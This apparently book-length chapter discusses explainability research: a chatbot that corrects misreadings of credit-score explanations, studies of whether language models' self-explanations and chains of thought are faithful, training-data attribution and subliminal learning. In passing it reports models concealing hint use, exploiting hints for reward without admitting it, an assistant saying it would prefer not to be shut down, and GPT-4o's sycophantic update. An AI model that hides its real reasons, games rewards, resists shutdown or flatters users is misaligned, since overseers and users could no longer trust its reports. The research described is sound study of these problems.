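Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that corrects the mistake first. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, it replies that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed. It then presents a feature importance chart, which answers the question.

They tested this online with 316 people. Each person studied either feature importance charts or ICE curves for two applicants. A third had no chatbot, a third had one that only explained what the chart or curve could not show, and a third had the full version. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that people answered correctly.

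| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that explained the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Scores also rose on the four questions that did have answers. For feature importance, they went from 67.6% with no chatbot to about 80% with either version. If the chatbots had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, these scores would have fallen.

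Some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the task. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes, compared with 10 for the others, and had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant. The extra time can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, because people spent similar amounts of time with them. A more important limitation is that no online group received extra explanations without the corrections, so the evidence that extra explanations are not enough comes from nine interviews. People who used the full chatbot still got more than a third of the six questions wrong minutes later.

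People who had learned the limits of the feature importance chart, without getting a second explanation, were better at recognising what it could not show. But they rated it as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart. A designer who chose explanations by how detailed or satisfying people found them, as Gyevnar and colleagues measured for cars, might therefore prefer the version that left people with more false beliefs.

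Like Tom's advisers, most of these people had little technical knowledge, and none was applying for credit. Specialists may make fewer mistakes, but Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models.

#### Why the repairs differ

The two sets of mistakes need different corrections. People who misread Alex's explanations were wrong about the network, and anyone with access to it can find the right answer by changing an input and rerunning the network, so a second explanation of the same network could help once the chatbot had pointed out the mistake.

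Tom's advisers drew a conclusion about salaries. They could not learn whether owning a plant raises anyone's pay from further explanations of the prediction system, even if they read them perfectly. They would need evidence about employees, for example from an employer who gave plants to randomly chosen staff and compared their later salaries with those of the other staff. The warning in Tešić and Hahn's experiment could only help people see that their conclusion did not follow.

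A person can also make one mistake without the other. Someone could learn to answer all ten questions about credit scores correctly, use the same skills to work out that a plant would raise Tom's predicted salary, and still advise him to buy one.

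## Experiments on whether language models report their own reasoning

A language model will usually write a fluent explanation if someone asks why it gave an answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". Asked why, it might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This explains why "Austin" is correct. It may also describe how the model produced the answer, but a model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin could write the same explanation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes the process that produced the output, and we can't tell from the text about Texas whether it is faithful.

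Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what a language model says when asked to explain its output never explains it. The model generates the explanation in a new run, predicting one piece of text after another, just as it generated the original answer. If the new run has no access to what happened inside the model during the first, the explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar argues that requesting both in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the apparent explanation still has no connection with the mechanism that produced the answer. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and contrasts them with the results of tools such as LIME and SHAP, which researchers calculate from the model itself.

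The argument is a good reason not to trust *E* on its wording alone. But "cannot" depends on the condition about access, which may be false. The same network writes both texts, and its input when it writes *E* normally includes the question and *O*. Most language models also have *attention layers*, which carry information computed at earlier words forward to later ones, so some results of the computation behind *O* could still be available when the model writes *E*. Sarkar is right that *E* is only another output, but it could still contain information about how *O* arose. Researchers need evidence about the process that doesn't come from the model's own account to find out whether it does.

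### How one model added 36 and 59

One way to get such evidence is to trace what happens inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

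This is the method that schools teach, and it proves that 95 is right. Inside the model, however, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a total near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrives at a total ending in 5.

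The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path contains a carried 1. The same components were active when the model described the school method, so being in a conversation had not made it switch to that method. Its account was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. But anyone who had been to school could have written the same account without knowing anything about the model. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

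The tracing method comes from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. It has four main steps:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate a large part of the original one, using up to 30 million units called *features*. Only a few hundred features are active at each piece of text, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.
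2. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is *aₛ* × *wₛₜ*, where *aₛ* is how active *s* is and *wₛₜ* is the strength of the connection between them.
3. They drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
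4. Since the diagram describes the imitation, they go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether the rest of the computation changes as the diagram predicts.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths exist and are largely separate. The evidence that researchers understand the last-digit path in detail is weaker, because suppressing "ends in 9" changed the answer to 91. By the logic that explains 98, it should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

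The method holds the attention layers' choices fixed, so the diagram shows which information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. The imitation also misses part of the model's computation, and the researchers can't interpret that part. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The 36 + 59 case therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own computation, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

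The same researchers traced the question about Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. For this model, the sentence about Texas would be a faithful but incomplete explanation. The unfaithful account of carrying the 1 has the same form, and both are correct as justifications.

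### Hints and chains of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. The model reads the chain of thought as it writes the answer, so the text can be one of the causes of the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. However, it may leave out other causes or include steps that never took place.

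Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote a calculation that it had actually performed. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate this cosine directly, but the user mentioned working out the answer by hand and getting 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5, although its chain of thought read as if it had found the cosine first and then multiplied. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought led to the new suggestion every time. On the square root problem, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested. The tracing could not explain why the model relied on the suggestion in the cosine problem.

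Tracing takes a lot of work for each example, so most tests of faithfulness use only the text. The researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and sees whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

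In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

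Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and several kinds of hint. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% overall. It varied little with model size but a great deal with the kind of hint and the method of judging. The last column of the table gives the rates from an alternative procedure, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

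| Hint | Answers that switched to the hinted one | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question includes an answer key | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grading system expects this answer" | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
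| "This comes from unauthorised access to the answer key" | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two procedures' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Suppose a chain of thought mentions that opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds. This would count as an acknowledgement if a key phrase is enough, but perhaps not if the judge checks whether the argument depends on the opinion. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but they admitted relying on it in only about half of cases.

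DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These figures therefore don't show that models became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer. Young compared answers with and without a hint, but some answers might have changed after any addition to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. If 3% of answers had switched to the hinted option by chance, that would be about 180 answers for each kind of hint. Those would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches after "you chose this answer", but less than 6% of the 3,232 switches after the stolen answer key. A faithful chain of thought would not cite the hint in these cases, because the hint had no influence. Measurement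 error could therefore explain part of the low rate for the first hint, and a control group with irrelevant additions would help to show how much.

#### The reasoning and the final answer

Users often read only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the chain of thought does. In a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, only the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and in 0.5% only the final answer did.

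Young calls this suppression, but the figures don't establish that, because a final answer is usually a summary that leaves out most of the chain of thought. The omission is more serious when the final answer gives different reasons from the chain of thought. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show an example in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, admits in its chain of thought that it is guessing, then gives a well-reasoned case for option C in its answer. They also found that such mismatches became more common when they told models to skip their reasoning or keep it short.

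Hint experiments can only detect when a model omits causes that researchers have planted. A chain of thought could mention the professor and misdescribe everything else, and the account of 36 + 59 was unfaithful without any hint. Models also sometimes contradict themselves in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues cite a model that answered "yes" when asked whether one Indian film came out later than another, and "yes" again when the films were reversed. At least one answer is false, so any justification for that answer must contain a mistake, however the model reached it.

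### Planted internal states

A model might give a correct self-report without any special knowledge of itself, by inferring the answer from the text of the conversation. Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers did something similar when they used general knowledge to guess what had influenced other people's judgments. A better test is to ask about a fact that the model can't infer from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such facts by changing the numbers inside Claude models while they were running.

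To find a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal state after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average state after the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that at least approximately represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its internal state as it replied. Someone reading the conversation could not tell whether Lindsey had added a concept, or which one.

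Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 different words, when Lindsey used the best layer of the network and the best strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Several controls address simpler explanations:

- The injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey added the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say "yes" more often.
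- The model might claim to detect something because this gives it an opening to mention the concept. In another version, Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of trials.
- Any disturbance might produce the same reports. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model noticed any, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

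The model failed far more often than it succeeded. With "ocean" injected, it once replied that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful replies contained details nobody could check, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up.

#### Locating the change

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, mention two criticisms of such experiments. The model may merely detect that something is abnormal, which need not involve any representation of its own states, and yes-or-no questions are unreliable because injections can make a model more likely to say "yes" in general. The researchers therefore ask the model where the change is. They give it a prompt listing ten labelled words, and either add a concept to its internal state at one of them or change nothing.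 The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct location after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Injecting random patterns of the same size gave results below chance, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance. The results are less impressive for LLaMA because, under some labelling schemes, it seldom answered "none" even when nothing had changed. Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts picked at random.

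The researchers then traced the reports to particular *attention heads*, the parts of an attention layer that pick out information from earlier words. In each model, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the location. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different word, that word usually became the model's most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. This internal explanation of a self-report shows that the report depended on the internal state it described, and that researchers could make the report false by redirecting one or two heads.

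Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. Critics who require a separate process that represents the model's own states would want more evidence. For faithfulness, whether the report depends on the state matters more than whether the process is called introspection, because a report that doesn't depend on a state can be right about it only by luck or inference.

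#### Remembering an earlier state

Explaining an earlier answer requires access to a state that existed before the explanation began. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model has such access by injecting a concept during one part of a conversation, removing it, and then asking the model whether a concept had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also described how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to about 0.8% without one. A model can therefore appear to lack access to its earlier states because of how the prompt is worded.

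Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question "why did you answer that?" Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the reply was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal state before the inserted reply, the model tended to say the word was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its internal state before the reply.

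This is direct evidence against Sarkar's assumption that a later explanation has no access to the earlier process, but it doesn't show that the explanation will be true. Lindsey had written "bread" in both cases, so the model was wrong when it accepted the word as its own.

#### Predicting behaviour and training detection

According to Zou and colleagues, Binder and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model given the same training for the task. If both models have the same evidence about the first model's past behaviour, the other model's lower score suggests that the first is also using internal information. But a model that predicts its behaviour correctly may still be unable to explain it, just as someone can predict that they will order coffee without knowing why they prefer it to tea.

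Rivera and Africa found in 2026 that training can also improve models' detection of planted states. But detecting a planted state did not necessarily help a model resist its influence, so a model could report what was changing its behaviour and still be affected by it.

### Which states a model can report

The planted-state experiments raise the question of why a model can report some of its states and not others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) proposes that Claude can mainly report a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies the patterns by calculating how a small change in one layer would affect the last layer:

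*J* = E[∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)]

Here *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, and E is an average over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. Applying the model's usual output step to the result gives each word a score for how strongly the present state would tend to make the model write it, now or later. Anthropic calls the collection of patterns the "J-space".

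In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered, and when they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. This is not very surprising on its own, because they had searched for patterns that influence what the model writes. The finding that the same patterns affect reasoning is more informative. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active before it answered, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. If Claude explained its original answer by saying that spiders have eight legs, it would be naming a step that contributed to that answer.

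Other processing seems to bypass these patterns. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Naming the language and writing in it depended on different internal states.

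This may explain the mistaken account of how the model added 36 and 59. If the estimate and the last digit are part of the automatic processing, a model could add correctly without being able to report how, and would describe the textbook method instead. Researchers could test this by checking whether patterns for those two paths appear in the J-space. If the explanation is right, models' accounts should be more reliable for problems with separate steps that have names, such as identifying the spider, than for skills like grammar.

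### When a justification is enough

Users often don't need a faithful report. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and then asks "why?" usually wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right. Sarkar uses this example to argue that describing the network's internals could confuse people who only need to decide whether to use the output. Similarly, for a child checking 36 + 59, an explanation that adds the ones and carries the 1 is better than a description of two parallel paths, because the child can repeat each step and the steps prove the sum regardless of which model wrote them.

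A justification is useful only to the extent that the user can check it. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. Its reply was that the case was real and appeared in legal databases, but the case did not exist. The lawyers needed to search one of those databases. A faithful account of how the model produced the case would have helped them mainly by showing that it had not searched one either.

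How the model reached its answer matters more when the user treats the model as an independent source. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her professor thinks the answer is B, and the chatbot agrees and gives a plausible argument for B. If she can follow the argument, she can judge it on its merits. Otherwise, she may count the reply as a second opinion in favour of B, and even a sound argument would not reveal that the model had only repeated her professor's opinion.

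Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should state that it is incapable of doing so, then offer arguments for and against its answer. "Incapable" is too strong in light of the later experiments, but it makes sense to separate arguments about an answer from an account of how the chatbot reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have truthfully introduced the steps it wrote as a way to check that 36 + 59 is 95, but it wrongly presented them as the steps it had taken.

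## Tracing an output to causes in training

A faithful account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 would describe its two parallel paths, but it would not explain why the model has those paths instead of the school method. As with Dretske's thermostat, the addition problem triggered the answer, but training had already set up the model to respond as it did. Explaining an output by a cause in training means claiming that the output would have been different if the developers had trained the system differently, for example without a certain document or with a different reward.

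Suppose a simple model predicts the mean of its training examples, which are 2, 4, 6 and 12. It predicts 6. If we leave out the 12 and train the model again, it predicts 4, so including the 12 raises the prediction by 2. Researchers call this a *leave-one-out* comparison, and we can make one for each example.

| Example left out | Prediction after retraining | Amount the example had added |
|---|---|---|
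| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 7.33 | −1.33 |

Each amount is only how much the prediction would change if that example were removed and the others stayed. The amounts add up to zero, so they aren't shares of the prediction. Removing the example that equals the prediction, 6, wouldn't change the prediction.

Leave-one-out comparisons can also miss causes. Suppose two web pages state the same fact and a model would learn it from either one. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so neither seems to have had an effect. We would have to remove both to see their effect.

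### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training a large model again for every example would cost far too much. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed estimating the result with *influence functions*, which come from statistical work of the 1970s. Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, such as a network's weights, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it does on the examples. With *n* training examples, the estimated effect of removing example *z* is:

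Change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The "test" is the case whose output we want to explain, and ∇*L* is a *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. From right to left, the parts are:

- ∇*L*(*z*), the gradient of the training loss, which measures how hard the example was pulling on each parameter.
- *H*⁻¹, the inverse Hessian. The *Hessian*, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and therefore how firmly the training data hold the parameters in place. Its inverse converts a pull into a movement.
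- ∇*L*(test), the gradient of the test loss, which converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case.

In the example of the mean, the only parameter is the prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing the 12 would change the prediction by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, when the true change is −2. The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the removed example. The error is a quarter of the true change with four examples and would be a millionth of it with a million.

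Suppose the right answer in a test case is 3. The gradient of the test loss is 6 − 3 = 3, so the estimated change in loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. Retraining would reduce the loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining a simple model that classified handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image, the estimates closely matched the changes after retraining. They also found a correctly labeled training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7, because the two images were very different as inputs to the model.

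#### Large networks

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. The Hessian is also too big to calculate. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Even retraining may not give a clear answer, because leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to chance differences between training runs (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*).

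Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that worked on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this reply but were mostly unrelated to it, such as a passage about bishops in colonial America that contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man close to death in a desert.

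The evidence is too weak to conclude that the assistant learned to fear death from novels. The influence was spread over many passages, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the training data. They also calculated influence for a model that had not yet had its final training as an assistant, whereas the reply came from a model that had. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks and are better understood as estimating a more limited change close to the trained parameters.

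### Checking influence against retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the data from which a model learned something. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. They then trained new models without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern, or that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. If the original model had learned the pattern or fact and the new model had not, the removed sentences together must have been a cause of that learning. The table shows how many of the ten most influential sentences had the expected content, using the best of three approximations.

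| What the model had learned | Top ten sentences with the pattern or both parts of the fact |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed texts | Up to 35% |
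| Facts, from Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

The method did far better than chance on facts, since it had to pick from five million other sentences. But an ordinary keyword search found sentences for the "himself" pattern every time.

A low figure doesn't always mean that the method picked the wrong sentences. Many of the others were relevant less directly, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under one approximation mentioned only one part of the fact. These could be real causes too, because a model trained on many sentences about Paris may output "Paris" when asked about France. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. It still got about 400 of them right after retraining without the sentences that seemed to teach them, so something else in the data must have been enough for those.

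Tracing an output to causes in training also depends on a contrast. For "himself" and "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues had to take each training sentence's influence on the correct version and subtract its influence on the incorrect one, to help explain why the model gives "himself" a higher probability than "herself". Without this subtraction, a method may return sentences about boys or injuries, which help explain why the model gives the whole sentence a high probability but not why it picks the right pronoun.

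These were small models, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. Other recent work is similarly cautious:

- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of influence corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing data or changing its weight.
- *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its attributions by retraining, which took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the influential sentences it had identified harmed the model's grammar more than removing the same number of random ones.
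- *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim about whose data mattered. This could be a real temptation if payments to authors depended on the result.

Finding the training data that most influenced an output is still a fundamental open problem, according to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They work backwards from a text the model has written, training the model slightly towards and away from that text and measuring which training examples it then predicts better or worse.

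### Matches are not causes

A simpler way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, the data contain 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in several steps:

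1. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data. An index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows makes this fast, much as a dictionary saves us from reading every entry.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

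OLMoTrace's search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data, and a user could open the source to check the claim.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. Liu and colleagues state that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as support for it. Many other pages mention the Space Needle, so the model might well have written the same sentence without the retrieved one. In the example of the mean, the training value 6 had no effect on the prediction even though it matches it exactly, and the value 12 raised the prediction by 2 without matching it.

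A search for exact words can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments found in many documents, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

### A preference learned from numbers

Some training causes have no visible connection with the output at all. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking case in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps:

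1. Researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains something other than numbers.
3. They train a second model, the "student", on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks cats, and may add remarks like "Purrfect!" The effect is strongest when both models started as the same model, but it is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, although *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since produced it in models that also process images.

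The numbers meet the test for a training cause, but they are not a reason for anything the student outputs. For example, "654, 823, 571" is not grounds for preferring cats. If we asked the student why it prefers cats, its answer might be that they are independent and clean, which would not explain why it started naming them after training on lists of numbers. Searching the lists for the word "cat" would not help either, because the researchers had removed all the words.

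A student's preference can depend on the method of training as much as on the numbers it was trained on. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 lists in different ways. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they froze those parameters and trained only a very small add-on. Training only the add-on therefore explains why this student prefers cats when another student with the same data does not.

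Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of such add-ons, known as LoRA, and was strongest when they were medium-sized. Feng and colleagues disagree on both points. They adjusted the speed of training separately for each size and found that the smallest add-ons had the strongest effect. They also found that training all the parameters can pass on the preference, but needs far more lists.

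Nief and colleagues studied what happens inside the student, using a model called Qwen whose standard instructions include its name. Most of the student's preference for cats depended on changes to the early layers at the word "Qwen". When they switched off the add-on at that word alone, the preference largely disappeared. Researchers can create the effect at will, but they still do not know why training on digits changes that part of the network in a way that favours cats.

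### What the tiger leaves open

Influence functions leave a similar gap. In a variant of the earlier cat example, an influence function shows that a picture of a tiger in the training data influenced the program's decision to classify the cat as a carnivore. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a reader could interpret this in at least two ways. The program may have learned that members of the cat family eat meat, or that striped animals do. The tiger picture's influence is the same in both cases, and retraining without the picture would confirm only that it mattered.

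The two interpretations lead to different expectations about other pictures. The program may call a zebra a carnivore if stripes matter, but it should get a lion right if the cat family matters. Jacovi and colleagues add a version in which the program misclassifies a lion as a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same picture of a tiger. A reader may then take the tiger as a contrast and ask what it has that the lion lacks. Stripes are an obvious answer, but the explanation does not mention them.

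We could learn more by changing the tiger picture instead of removing it. Koh and Liang have a second formula, which estimates how an output would change if a training example were slightly different. We could use it to estimate the effect of erasing the tiger's stripes. If the verdict on the cat hardly changed, the stripes in that picture probably mattered little. This would still be a fact about the program's history. To find out what the program responds to now, we would need to examine it or test it on zebras.

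#### The case for studying the history

The machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra made the opposite complaint in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. She argues that researchers who study only the finished model can easily mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis. She compares this to how Europeans once explained the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. They believed the host bird was honoured to feed the cuckoo's chick. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they saw that the host was being tricked.

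Training can leave traces in a model that look important but no longer do anything, like the human tailbone. Other traces may be side effects that never did anything. In one of Saphra's examples, researchers find that a language model represents two words more similarly if they are close together in the grammatical structure of a sentence. The model may be using grammar, or it may only have learned that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. The finished model is compatible with both explanations, but evidence from earlier in training favours grammar for some models, because they learn short phrases first and learn longer connections more easily when they can build them from those phrases.

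Saphra also describes training many text classifiers with her colleagues. The classifiers fell into distinct groups that behaved differently on new kinds of text. The researchers suspected that training had trapped the models in different solutions, but one group might have been at an earlier stage on the way to the other. To test this, they checked copies of the models saved at several points in training. Models at the centre of each group became more firmly part of it over time, which supported their suspicion, although some models moved to the better group.

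Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several copies of the model saved during training, which takes little effort. The training history is evidence about the mechanism but not a substitute for it. She accepts that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims need no history, such as the claim that a unit becomes active when the input has a certain property. The most direct way to find out whether a trace is just a leftover with no current function is to disable it in the finished model and see whether the output changes. She objects to relying on this test alone because disabling a part can put the network into an unusual state and cause erratic behaviour, so the result may mislead. When the test and the training history agree, we have more reason to trust both.

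### A developer explains its chatbot

Developers often explain a fault by its causes in training, because they control training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

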